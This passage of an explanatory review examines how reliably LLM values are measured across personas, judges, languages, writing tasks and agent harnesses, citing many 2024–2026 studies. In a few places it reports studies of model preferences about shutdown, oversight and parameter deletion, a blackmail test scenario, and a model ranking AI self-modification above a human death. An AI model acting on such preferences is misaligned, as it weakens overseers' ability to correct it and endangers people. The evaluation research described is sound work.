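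The researchers gave each model a 57-item value questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts, and compared the results with answers from 53,472 people. One prompt assigned no character. The others assigned a name, a set of demographic details, a short biography that the model had written, or a "value anchor", such as being a person who values obeying all rules and laws. The relationships between values in the models' answers closely resembled the human pattern when the prompt gave a value anchor, but did not show that pattern when it assigned no character.

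This is good evidence that the models had learned which values go together. But a single sentence in the prompt was enough to produce a coherent set of measured values, so a tester who assigns personas has to separate the prompt's effect from that of training.

To test whether a model's trained values stay stable across personas, a developer could reverse Schwager and colleagues' design by making the model the object of measurement and the character a facet. A model with a stable commitment to honesty should avoid deceiving users whichever character it plays, even if it answers a questionnaire as a liar would when playing one.

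*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) had five leading models, including versions of GPT and Claude, rewrite its prompts. Scores on the 40-item value questionnaire varied across the rewritten prompts by 9.3% of their average, compared with 2.5% for decisions in scenarios. This suggests decisions are less sensitive to wording than self-descriptions are. But a percentage of the average depends on the scale, and a model whose scores are near the maximum has little room to vary, so the true difference may be smaller.

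### What more sampling can't remove

For a single model's average score, the formula applied to the blackmail scenario had two sources of error, scenarios and runs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a fuller version for tests in which other language models act as judges and score the answers. Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. For a test at one temperature, the variance of the estimated average is the sum of ten terms, each divided by a different number:

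| Source of variance | Divided by |
|---|---|
| Items | items |
| Prompt wordings | wordings |
| Judges | judges |
| Item by wording | items × wordings |
| Item by temperature | items |
| Wording by temperature | wordings |
| Item by judge | items × judges |
| Wording by judge | wordings × judges |
| Remaining interactions | items × wordings × judges |
| Differences between reruns | items × wordings × judges × reruns |

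Rerunning the same prompts reduces only the last term. Adding items reduces six of the ten terms, but doesn't change those for wordings, judges, wording by temperature and wording by judge. If the variance between judges is .01 and the tester uses one judge, the standard error can't fall below √.01, or .10, however many items there are.

Messing treats items and wordings as random, but treats temperature and the choice of judge as fixed because testers usually pick those two deliberately. The effect of a fixed choice shrinks only if the tester repeats the test with other choices and averages the results. Otherwise, Messing recommends reporting how much the score depends on the choice.

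In a safety benchmark with three judges, differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average, while prompt wording accounted for less than 0.5%. Ignoring error from the choice of judge and wording can make a large test more misleading than a small one. Messing simulated tests with one judge and one wording, using data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With 2,000 comparisons, the usual 95% confidence intervals contained the correct value only 78% of the time. They contained it less often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around the result for that one judge and wording.

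Messing's low figure for wording covers only wordings that keep the same answer format, which may explain why it seems to contradict Schwager and colleagues. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Messing excluded a fifth, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, because many of its replies were cut off before the answer. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. The apparent effect of wording can therefore depend on which wordings the tester treats as equivalent.

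Some errors don't appear in the formula. If every judge makes the same mistake, they will agree, and averaging their scores won't remove the mistake. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with how much the teachers' pupils learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, and combining the models' ratings made the results worse. Similarly, an honesty test with no sales scenarios may give a precise average but miss the situations in which a model lies.

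### Preferences and safety scores in frontier models

*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) comes closest to applying generalizability theory to the values of frontier models. The study used five methods to measure the preferences of eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, over 15 outcomes such as shutdown, human oversight and losing their memory between conversations. In one method, the model chose between two outcomes, and in another it predicted such a choice. Two methods offered the model points on increasingly unfavorable terms and recorded when it stopped accepting them. In the last, the model said how much of one outcome it would trade for another.

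Hung tested whether the differences between models in how they ranked the outcomes carried over from one method to another, and mostly they didn't. Of the variance that distinguished one model's ranking from another's, 87.6% depended on the method and 12.4% carried over. The coefficient was .051 with one method used once and .348 with five methods used five times each. Doubling the repeats would raise the latter only to .378, while doubling the methods would raise it to .516. Reaching .80 would take about 38 methods.

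The coefficients behind this average varied widely between outcomes. The coefficient was .894 for the models' attitudes to human oversight, which is high enough for most purposes, but zero for four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's parameters and the loss of memory.

The analysis covers only five of the eight models, because Claude and two others gave too many unusable answers. Those five ranked the outcomes similarly, with correlations of .62 to .95 between their average rankings. The low coefficients may therefore partly reflect how little the models differed, as with the models that are all agreeable. But this can't explain why the methods produced different average rankings of the outcomes. The ranking from choices between two outcomes had a correlation of .01 with the ranking from one of the rising-cost tests and −.29 with the ranking from the other. Hung could not rule out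 that a reversed scale caused the negative correlation, but the .01 is enough to show that the methods are not interchangeable.

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) calculated a coefficient for safety scores instead of preferences. The study tested six frontier models on benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, over-refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), each in four software setups. The coefficient for a single overall safety score was .25, and the interaction between model and benchmark accounted for about 59% of the random variance. The safest model on one benchmark was often not the safest on another. This is a good reason to distrust an overall safety score, but it is weaker evidence about whether any one value is stable, because a model can avoid flattery and still refuse too many harmless requests.

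The 95% confidence interval for that coefficient ran from 0 to .88, so the measure could be anything from useless to very good. Gringras scored more than 60,000 responses, but the coefficient depends on differences between models, and the study included only six.

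## Value questions asked in several languages

Translation changes every word of a prompt, so it is a harder test of a model's values than changing the option labels. It is also useful in practice, because developers release the same model to users who speak many languages.

### Eight thousand questions

In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024), Moore, Deshpande and Yang tested several large open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o, all of which have since been replaced. They had GPT-4 write questions about topics in the United States, China, Germany and Japan, some controversial (euthanasia, nuclear power) and some not (Thanksgiving, Mount Fuji). Counting translations, the set contains about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. Without them, it contains 3,793 questions on 180 topics.

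The researchers compared each model's answers in four ways:

- across paraphrases of one question
- across different questions about one topic
- between multiple choice and a paragraph of free text, which another model classified as supporting or opposing the topic
- across English, Chinese, German and Japanese versions of one question

A multiple-choice answer consists of two probabilities, one for supporting the topic and one for opposing it. To score a set of answers, the researchers find the central distribution closest to all of them and average the answers' distances from it. They measure distance with a variant of the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. A score of 0 means the answers are identical. A model that is certain of "support" in half of its answers and of "oppose" in the other half scores about .46, the maximum for two options.

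Moore and colleagues also tested 165 people in the United States, in English only. Of these, 84 answered several questions about one topic and 81 answered paraphrases. The table shows how inconsistent the answers were across questions on the same topic.

| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .29 | 0 | .44 |
| Llama 3 after post-training | .19 | 0 | .45 |
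| Llama 3 base model | .12 | .07 | .20 |

The models look more consistent than the people, but the comparison favors them. A person who is torn can only answer yes or no, whereas a model can give "yes" a probability of 55% on one question and 45% on the next, which barely changes its score. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they probably overestimate human inconsistency, and the gap shrank when they compared only the final answers.

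The same feature of the measure may explain why base models appeared more consistent than post-trained models. A base model that always put about 50% on each option would get a nearly perfect score without favoring either. After post-training, Llama 3 scored about 0 on women's rights and .4 on euthanasia, while its base model scored about .1 and .2. Post-training may have made Llama 3's answers firmer, so any disagreement between them counts for more.

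Some of the disagreement is also reasonable. The euthanasia questions ask whether euthanasia should be legal and whether people could misuse it if it were. Someone can sensibly answer yes to both, but the scoring counts the first yes as support for legalization and the second as opposition.

Models were much more consistent on uncontroversial topics than on controversial ones. Llama 3 was more than twice as consistent, though GPT-4o was only about 17% more consistent. The models were biased toward answering "yes", which could produce this result because "yes" meant support in 94% of the uncontroversial American questions but only 65% of the controversial ones. However, overall consistency changed little when the researchers kept only the questions in which "yes" meant support, so the bias is probably not the main explanation. This check can't rule out the bias as a cause of consistency across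 paraphrases or translations, where a model that always answers "yes" looks perfectly stable.

Changing the answer format made most models somewhat less consistent. Moore and colleagues describe the large models as also relatively consistent across translations, although all of them, including the Chinese model Yi, were most consistent in English on American topics. Part of the difference between languages may come from the questions. The researchers found three changes of meaning among 657 English paraphrases of controversial questions, but bilingual annotators judged that the paraphrases had the same meaning in only 69% of the German, Chinese and Japanese sets.

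Consistent answers to a question don't show which value produced them. When Moore and colleagues told models to answer according to a named Schwartz value, such as universalism, the relevant value usually influenced the answer less than unrelated ones. Naming the value in a single word may be too weak a prompt, since Rozen and colleagues got coherent sets of values by describing the value in a sentence.

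### Newer models in English and Russian

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, gave 20 models 224 short stories, each ending in a choice between two legitimate actions. Half of the stories measure emancipative values, meaning whether a model prefers autonomy and equality to obedience. The other half measure whether it prefers secular to sacred values. Both dimensions come from the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which political scientists built from the World Values Survey. Eleven of the models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and several from Russian companies, answered the same stories in English and Russian.

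The models ranked in much the same order in English and Russian, with rank correlations of .90 for emancipative values and .79 for secular ones. The correlations were .97 and .99 when the models answered in English at a different temperature, so changing the language affected the order more than changing the randomness of the answers did. Between the two languages, scores moved by an average of 2.9 percentage points on emancipative values and 3.6 on secular values, and DeepSeek had the largest shift, at 7.1 points. Ten of the eleven models gave more emancipative answers in Russian than in English.

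A few translations could explain shifts this small. Each dimension has 112 stories, so a net change of about three choices moves a score by 2.9 points. Three of the Russian stories have only 31% to 54% as many words as the English originals, so they may have lost some content. When Didenko and colleagues treated every reply as a separate observation, 11 of the 22 comparisons between languages were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, but none were when they treated each story as one observation. The second method is the right one for claims about other stories, for the same reason that more runs of the blackmail scenario do not support claims about other scenarios.

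The ranking may have stayed stable partly because some models tend to pick the second option. The researchers always presented the options in the same order, and the emancipative or secular choice came second in 129 of the 141 stories where an automatic check could identify it. A model with this tendency would therefore score high in either language. The researchers report that a pilot test found no substantial effect of order, but they kept no record of which models or how many stories it covered. Two of the eleven models also gave identical answers, so the ranking effectively covers ten models.

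The models' role in the story mattered more than the language. They chose the emancipative or secular option in 80% of the stories where they judged someone else's behavior and 57% of those where they acted as an agent. Each role had its own stories, which may explain part of the gap. The models' rankings in different roles correlated at an average of .65 for emancipative values and .35 for secular ones. Because the stories differed, even perfectly stable models would have reached correlations of only about .80 and .56.

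An earlier study by the same team had found that changing the language often altered a model's answers more than changing the model did. Didenko and colleagues attribute the difference in results mainly to using full stories instead of brief questions about attitudes. This is plausible, but the two studies also used different models, languages and theories of values.

### Bribes in nine languages

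*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (Powdthavee, 2026) tested one reason a model might hold different values in different languages. People who live with corrupt officials may discuss bribery more leniently than people who don't, and a model could learn this leniency from text in their language. Six models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, rated how acceptable actions were on a 1–5 scale in nine languages, from Danish to Bengali.

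In the first study, the questions named the institution and the offense, such as an informal payment to an official for a permit. Ratings of these offenses differed no more between languages than ratings of private dilemmas, such as lying to a friend. The second study added ambiguous stories that left the state of the institution unclear. Ratings of these stories differed more between languages than ratings of private dilemmas (p = .007). But Powdthavee's main preregistered comparison, between ambiguous and explicit stories, was not significant (p = .086).

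Differences in ratings also did not clearly follow differences in the quality of institutions. The correlation across all nine languages was .16 and not significant. It rose to .52 without Chinese, but Powdthavee decided to exclude Chinese after seeing the data and rightly calls that result exploratory.

Translation may have contributed to the one clear difference. GPT-4o wrote a natural and a literal version of each explicit story and private dilemma in each language, but only a literal version of each ambiguous story. If the analysis averaged the two versions, their peculiarities would partly cancel out, which would make ratings of private dilemmas look more alike across languages than ratings of ambiguous stories.

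In generalizability theory, language is a facet, like wording or scenario. If a tester uses only one translation per language, a difference in scores between languages could come from the language or from the translation. To separate the two, the tester can commission several independent translations into each language and check whether scores differ more between languages than between translations into the same language.

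The tester also needs to know how much a model's answers vary when the same question is repeated in the same language. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, asked ten commercial models questions from the European Social Survey 20 times each, in English only. Claude Opus 4.6 departed from its most common answer about 5% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 about 25%. If a tester asked DeepSeek V4 each question once in English and once in German, many of its answers could differ even if language had no effect.

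### When a different score is not a different value

Even a difference that recurs in every run may not be a difference in values. Psychologists usually describe an answer to a questionnaire item like this:

item score = intercept + (loading × latent value) + error

The latent value is the quantity the tester wants to measure, such as how much a model values honesty. The loading is how many points the item score rises when the latent value rises by one. The intercept is the score the item would get if the latent value were zero, so it reflects how easy the item is to endorse. Measurement invariance means that these features of the items are the same in every group or condition. Researchers distinguish three main levels:

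| Level | What is the same in both languages | What a tester can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items reflect which value | Whether the items group into the same values |
| Metric | The loadings as well | The gap between two models in one language with the gap in the other |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Average scores in one language with averages in the other |

Suppose a questionnaire asks how wrong four actions are, on a scale from 1 to 5. In English, every item has an intercept of 1 and a loading of .8. Model A's honesty is 4 and Model B's is 3. Ignoring error, Model A scores 1 + (.8 × 4), or 4.2, on every item, and Model B scores 3.4.

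In the second language, the translator renders "deceive a customer" as something closer to "bend the truth". Bending the truth seems less wrong, so this item's intercept falls to .5.

| | Honesty | Average in English | Average in the second language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 4.20 | 4.075 |
| Model B | 3 | 3.40 | 3.275 |

Both models now seem slightly less honest in the second language, although neither has changed. If a company requires an average of 4.1, Model A passes in English and fails in the second language. Repeating the test would only make the false difference more statistically significant. But the gap between the models is still .80, so a tester who only wants to know which model is more honest gets the right answer.

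Researchers look for such problems with confirmatory factor analysis. They specify which items should reflect which value, then calculate how well this model reproduces the relationships between the answers. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual standards for a good fit. Two indices, the CFI and TLI, compare the model with one in which the items are unrelated, and should be at least .95. A third, the RMSEA, measures the remaining error and should be at most .06. If the model fits in each language, researchers force the loadings to be equal across languages, then the intercepts, and check whether the fit becomes much worse. They commonly reject a constraint if it lowers the CFI by more than .01.

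In the example, forcing the intercepts to be equal would worsen the fit because one item has changed and three have not. The tester could drop that item and find that each model is equally honest in both languages. But if milder wording in all four translations lowered every answer by half a point, the test could not distinguish this from a fall in honesty of .5/.8, or .625. A model that agrees more readily in one language would also have its scores shifted in the same direction on every item, so the tester would need reverse-keyed items to expose this bias.

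Didenko and colleagues reject measurement invariance for their benchmark because scores change with the conditions. But scores could also change because the values themselves changed, so the score differences alone can't establish whether invariance holds.

### Who are the respondents?

Factor analysis relies on differences between respondents. It can show that two items measure the same value only if respondents who score higher on one tend to score higher on the other. Psychologists normally use hundreds of people, but a tester of language models has to choose whether to treat models, personas or repeated samples as the respondents.

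Eleven models are far too few for a questionnaire with dozens of items. A tester can easily create hundreds of personas, but the results would describe the model's role-play. Repeated samples may hardly vary. If the tester asks all the items in one conversation, the answers may be related only because the model imitates its earlier replies. The same questionnaire could therefore pass an invariance test across models but fail it across personas.

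Sühr and colleagues gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Without personas, the answers varied too little to analyze, even at higher temperatures. They then used 100 personas made up of short statements such as "I love to hike". In another version, they supplied the first answer and let the model complete the rest of the questionnaire.

In people's answers, the items form five clear groups, one for each trait, with reverse-keyed items pointing the opposite way. None of the three models reproduced this structure in any version, though GPT-4 came closest. These are the results for the five-trait model when each persona answered all the items in one conversation:

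| | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | .32 | .39 |
| GPT-3.5 | .36 | .10 |
| GPT-4 | .58 | .12 |
| People (a different Big Five questionnaire) | .71 | .07 |
| Usual standard | at least .95 | at most .06 |

The human data also fall short of the usual standard for fit. They reach an acceptable or nearly acceptable fit with a more detailed statistical model that allows for subdivisions of each trait and a tendency to agree, but the same analysis produced no solution for any of the language models. In the simpler analysis, Llama 2 had the worst fit even though its average reliability was .94.

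A hundred personas is a small sample for 60 items, and someone's love of hiking reveals little about how anxious they are. The models are also old. The results are still good evidence against scoring those models as if they were people. But a model could have stable values that are organized differently from human ones, and testing for this would require comparing the structure of its answers in two languages. Sühr and colleagues didn't run this kind of invariance test between groups of models because the human structure didn't fit any of them well enough to begin one.

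### How much invariance is enough?

Some questionnaires fail these tests even when people answer them. Wightman and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Alemán and Woods, who found that value scales from the World Values Survey lack even configural and metric invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. By contrast, there is evidence of metric invariance for the short Schwartz questionnaire in the European Social Survey. Half of the benchmark by Didenko and colleagues draws on the human index of emancipative values. They report that Sokolov found this index is not equivalent across countries, except in its questions about personal choices such as abortion and divorce.

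Christian Welzel, who created that index, argues that researchers have overstated the problem. Several others, including Funder, who also took part in the person-situation debate, agree that strict invariance is too demanding. Bart Meuleman and colleagues reply that ignoring violations of invariance distorts the conclusions.

Critics of strict invariance are right that a measure can be useful without passing every test. A tester who only wants to rank models doesn't need equal intercepts. The ranking only has to hold across several independent translations, as long as the tester also varies the order of the answer options to rule out a shared bias. To compare average scores, the tester could use partial invariance, which requires only some of the items to have matching loadings and intercepts, and base the comparison on those items. This works if most of the items are translated well, since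 a test can't identify the faulty items when nearly all the items share the same fault.

Evidence from outside the questionnaire can help with that problem. Suppose models that score 4 on honesty in English deceive users in 2% of English conversations. If models that score 4 in Russian deceive users in 2% of comparable Russian conversations, the two scores mean much the same in practice, whatever the fit indices are. If the Russian rate is 10%, the company needs a higher passing score in Russian.

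Bilingual people can answer both versions as another check. If their scores fall by as much as the models' do, the translation is a likely cause, although people may also express somewhat different values in different languages.

To test a commitment such as never deceiving users, a developer can also skip the questionnaire and count deceptive replies in each language. The raters need to apply the same standard in every language, which the developer can check by having bilingual raters judge replies in both of their languages.

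## The same choice inside a news article, an essay or a Reddit post

A translated question is still a question, but people often ask models to produce something, such as an article or a video script. The model makes many choices as it writes, which may include which country to praise or which disaster to put in the headline. A tester who asks only direct questions needs to know whether the model would choose the same way during such tasks. The best-known claim that it would comes from research on utilities, which suggests that large models rank very different outcomes in one fairly consistent order.

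### Inferring utilities from choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing it to answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders, usually ten times each.

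The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, based on an idea that the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. An outcome's utility is a number for how strongly the respondent favors it. In Thurstone's account, this number varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and the respondent picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. The probability of choosing x over y is therefore:

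P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. Suppose curing a disease has a mean utility of 1.2 and a variance of .64, while receiving a car has a mean of .4 and a variance of .36. The means differ by .8 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the model should choose the cure with probability Φ(.8), or 79%.

If a model reliably chose a kayak over a horse, a horse over a car and a car over a kayak, no utilities could reproduce all three choices. In the largest models, such cycles made up less than 1% of the triples the researchers sampled. The fitted utilities also predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones.

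Mazeika and colleagues used the utilities to calculate exchange rates between goods. They found that the utility of N units of a good usually follows a curve:

utility = a × ln(N) + b

Suppose a is 1 for lives in both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then has the same utility as e^2.3, or about ten, American lives. The researchers report roughly this rate for OpenAI's GPT-4o. If the gap in b were 1.6, the rate would be about five to one, so a modest change in utility can halve an exchange rate.

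To check whether the utilities depended on phrasing, the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, reworded them, added typos, relabeled the options and put long extracts of software code before each question. The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini correlated strongly across all these versions, and at more than .99 across sampling temperatures.

Because the list of outcomes is so varied, the correlation can stay high even when many utilities change. Suppose 90% of the variance in utilities lies between domains, such as saving lives and receiving money, and 10% lies within them. If a new prompt kept each domain's average but completely reshuffled the outcomes inside it, the correlation would still be about .90. The most alarming claims, such as the one about Japanese and American lives, concern differences within a domain.

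### Letting the model decline to choose

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had GPT-4o compare the value of lives in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model ranked some countries above others. On a five-point scale that included "no preference", it chose that option for every pair. Khan and colleagues conclude that models largely construct such answers in response to how the tester asks, rather than revealing stable preferences.

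However, we would expect a developer to train a model to say "no preference" about human lives. The model could give this answer and still lean the same way whenever it has to choose. Mazeika and colleagues had also allowed for one kind of indifference. When GPT-4o chose between a car and $3,000, it picked whichever was option A, and they counted this as a tie. It chose the money when they raised the sum to $10,000 and the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Their ranking of countries remained after this correction. A forced choice can therefore show which way a model leans, but not whether it would act on that leaning if it could decline to choose.

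Khan and colleagues also gave five models 180 survey questions, and either reversed the answer options or changed whether the model had to reply in numbers or words. These changes often shifted answers by more than the standard deviation of average opinions across 15 countries. This result may be compatible with the strong correlations in *Utility Engineering*, because national averages differ by only about .11 on a scale from 0 to 1, while outcomes such as a kayak and an asteroid strike are far apart in utility. The same small shift could therefore reverse a comparison between two countries but hardly affect a correlation across 500 outcomes.

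### Making one outcome better

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested whether a model's preferences extend to slightly different outcomes. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. After checks by people and another model, they kept 100 ladders. To give an invented example, a ladder might run from a drug that slightly eases a disease to one that cures it.

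They compared every step with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each. A model should choose the cure over a new stadium at least as often as it chooses a moderately good drug over the stadium, so the rate at which it chooses a step should never fall as the steps improve. Across 16 model configurations, an average of only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences met this standard. Yet when the models compared two steps of one ladder directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time.

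Larger models were not reliably more consistent. Among three sizes of GPT-5.4, the middle one did best. Reasoning before answering raised the GPT-5.4 models' scores by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The standard is too strict because a single changed answer out of 20 can make a sequence fail, and too lenient because a sequence that never changes passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, 80.1%, but the smallest share of sequences with a statistically reliable trend, 58%. Some of its success may come from outcomes it always chose or always rejected, however much the researchers improved them. The scores are therefore a poor way to rank models, but the gap between 59.5% and 97% is hard to dismiss. Models that can tell which version of an outcome is better often fail to apply that order when they compare those versions with something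 else.

### Changing the task around the choice

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same options in five deployment contexts, or surrounding tasks: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a script for a vlog (a video diary) and a neutral prompt containing only the question. In all but the neutral prompt, the researchers named the task in a line at the top and, after the options, told the model to reason within that task before choosing A or B. They report that the same general patterns appeared when the models answered without reasoning first.

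In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes" or cooler people. The other two, which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy, were more factual. The second experiment used 50 outcomes similar to those in *Utility Engineering*. The models made over 1.2 million choices in total.

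Five contexts form ten pairs, so testing six traits gave 60 comparisons between contexts for each model and 300 overall. The models' choices between countries shifted significantly in 37% of the 300 comparisons.

| | Significant shifts out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 |

Chance alone would produce about three shifts per model at the usual 5% threshold. The test may also miss some real shifts because it sums changes across all pairs of countries, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

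Trhlik and colleagues then checked whether any change to the prompt would have had the same effect. With Llama 3.3 70B, paraphrasing the prompt produced significant shifts in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%, about the rate expected by chance), and changing the context in 22 of 60 (37%). The results are therefore unlikely to come from incidental wording, although this control covers only one model and one of the two experiments.

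### What happened to the utilities

The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts. The rank correlation averaged .96, and disasters such as nuclear war stayed near the bottom in every context. But 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Among outcomes about human life, the average correlation was .88, and for Qwen's two most different contexts it was only .42. In the most worrying example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one human death in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay. It did so for two regions in the vlog script and for none in the other contexts.

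To compare exchange rates, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's mean utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models. This median ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude.

The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme contexts for each pair of outcomes, so it overstates the typical difference between two contexts, which was a factor of 1.55. Ratios are also unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. A rise from .1 to .2, for example, halves the ratio. Even across five repeats of a single context, the largest ratio would exceed the smallest by chance. The changes in rank are firmer evidence, since the researchers tested them for significance. Still, the claim that GPT-4o would trade ten American lives for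 one Japanese life is best read as a result for one kind of prompt.

In generalizability theory, deployment context is another facet, and a tester who uses only the neutral prompt has sampled only one of its conditions. The context can also change how models rank. In a smaller experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write about 100 topics in each context, then used software to score the emotions and personality traits in the texts. The agreement between the models' rankings in different contexts corresponds to an average correlation of about .58, although the differences between models were small.

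### The neutral prompt is not an average

A bare question did not reveal what the models do on average across tasks. If it had, the neutral prompt's ranking of outcomes would have been closer to the other four rankings than they were to one another. Instead, an outcome's rank differed by an average of 2.7 places between the neutral prompt and another context, compared with 2.4 places between two of the other contexts. Only the Reddit post's ranking differed more from the rest. The models' reasoning under the neutral prompt was also formal, like a school essay, and more hedged than in any other context.

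The neutral prompt also shifted the country rankings in a consistent direction. Trhlik and colleagues were following up an audit by Kerche and colleagues, which used bare questions and concluded that ChatGPT systematically favors the richer countries of the Global North. All five models in the new study ranked those countries higher under the neutral prompt than they did on average across contexts, and ranked the Global South higher in the vlog script. On matters of taste, three of the five leaned toward the Global South overall. An audit that uses only bare questions may therefore overstate a model's bias toward the North. Because all five models shifted the same way, the pattern reflects something they share rather than a trait specific to one model.

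### Is the model voicing an author?

A model writing a Reddit post may choose what a typical Reddit user would choose, just as a speechwriter can praise low taxes for one client and public spending for another without changing her own views. The model's own priorities could then be the same in all five contexts, and the study would have measured its assumptions about different kinds of authors.

Mazeika and colleagues' results make this plausible. They told a model that it was a particular politician and inferred its utilities from its choices as usual. Its utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at .98, while its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump correlated at .13. The method therefore measures the utilities of whichever character the model is playing. Trhlik and colleagues used tasks instead of persona prompts to avoid telling the model to be someone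 else. But a Reddit post implies a certain kind of author, and they acknowledge that the vlog script makes the model speak as the user. They also leave open whether the contexts changed the model's preferences or its guesses about what the user expected.

The answers to factual questions are harder to explain this way. Claude's answers about which country has the higher life expectancy differed significantly between contexts in 6 of the 10 pairs, and its answers about democracy did so in 8. A vlogger and a journalist may have different tastes, but both would normally want to get life expectancy right. Still, a model could be imitating a careless author, so these results don't rule out imitation.

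A better test would have the model make two decisions during the same task. Suppose it is writing about two charities and must say which is more deserving. It must also decide which of them will receive a donation from the company running the test, and the text won't mention the donation. These invented figures show how often it would choose the first charity:

| | In the text | For the donation |
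|---|---|---|
| News article | 50% | 50% |
| Reddit post, if the model only voices the author | 75% | 50% |
| Reddit post, if the task changes the model's own choices | 75% | 75% |

The last pattern could also appear if the model stayed in character while deciding on the donation. But the money would still go to a different charity because of the writing task, so comparing the model to a speechwriter would no longer excuse the change.

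The explanation matters to a developer because the remedies differ. If the model is expressing an imagined author's views, clearer instructions about whose views to express might be enough. If the task changes the model's own choices, the developer may need to train it on a wider range of tasks. The explanation matters much less to a newspaper that relied on an audit with neutral prompts, which found that the model treats countries evenly. If the model's articles consistently favor some countries, readers will see the bias in either case.

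Voicing an author also excuses some changes in a model's choices better than others. A model can reasonably call different countries "cool" in a vlog and in a school essay. But the relative value it places on saving a life in Kenya or in Canada shouldn't depend on the format of the text, unless the user has asked for someone else's opinion.

An auditor can find out how much the task matters by asking the same questions during the tasks the model will perform, with several wordings of each. Trhlik and colleagues asked about each pair of outcomes 20 times per context, so an auditor who asked four times could cover five times as many contexts, 25 in all, with the same number of choices.

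## The same model as a chatbot and as an agent

A model that writes a news article produces only text, and a person decides what to do with it. A model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, such as functions that send email or move money, and let it carry out a task on its own. An agent's mistakes take effect at once, whereas a bad answer in a chat does harm only if someone acts on it. An agent's task can take dozens of steps, and the result of each step becomes part of the prompt for the next, so an early choice changes the situation in which the model makes later ones. The agent works inside a harness, the software that gives the model instructions and a list of tools, runs the tools it chooses, and stores notes for later.

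A company that buys a finished agent can treat the model and its harness as a single respondent. But a developer that wants to learn about the values it trained into the model has to treat the harness as a facet, like wording or language, and test the model in several harnesses.

### Hiding a conflict inside a task

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents in 394 simulated settings, each a small program with its own data and tools. Each of the 4,335 tasks sets two values against each other. The values come from 28 psychological value systems, such as Schwartz's. Language models wrote the settings and tasks, and psychologists reviewed all of them, discarding 785 of the original 5,120 tasks.

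The task description never mentions the conflict. In a hypothetical example, an agent has to find cover for a sick employee and could do so faster by telling her colleagues what is wrong with her. What it looks up and sends shows how much weight it gives her privacy.

Each task comes with two model solutions, one favoring each value, and a list of actions that distinguish them. A scoring guide turns these actions into questions, and a language model, DeepSeek V3.2, reads the full record of what the agent did and awards 0, 1 or 2 points for each. The agent's score for a value on a task is:

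score = 10 × (sum of weight × points) ÷ (2 × sum of weights)

Suppose privacy has three questions with weights of 2, 1 and 1, and the agent gets 2, 1 and 0 points on them. It earns 5 of 8 possible weighted points, so its privacy score is 10 × 5/8, or 6.25. If it scores 8 for the competing value, that value wins the task. To rank the values, the researchers fit a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each value a strength. The probability that one value beats another is its strength divided by the sum of both strengths. A value with strength 3 should beat one with strength 1 in 75% of tasks.

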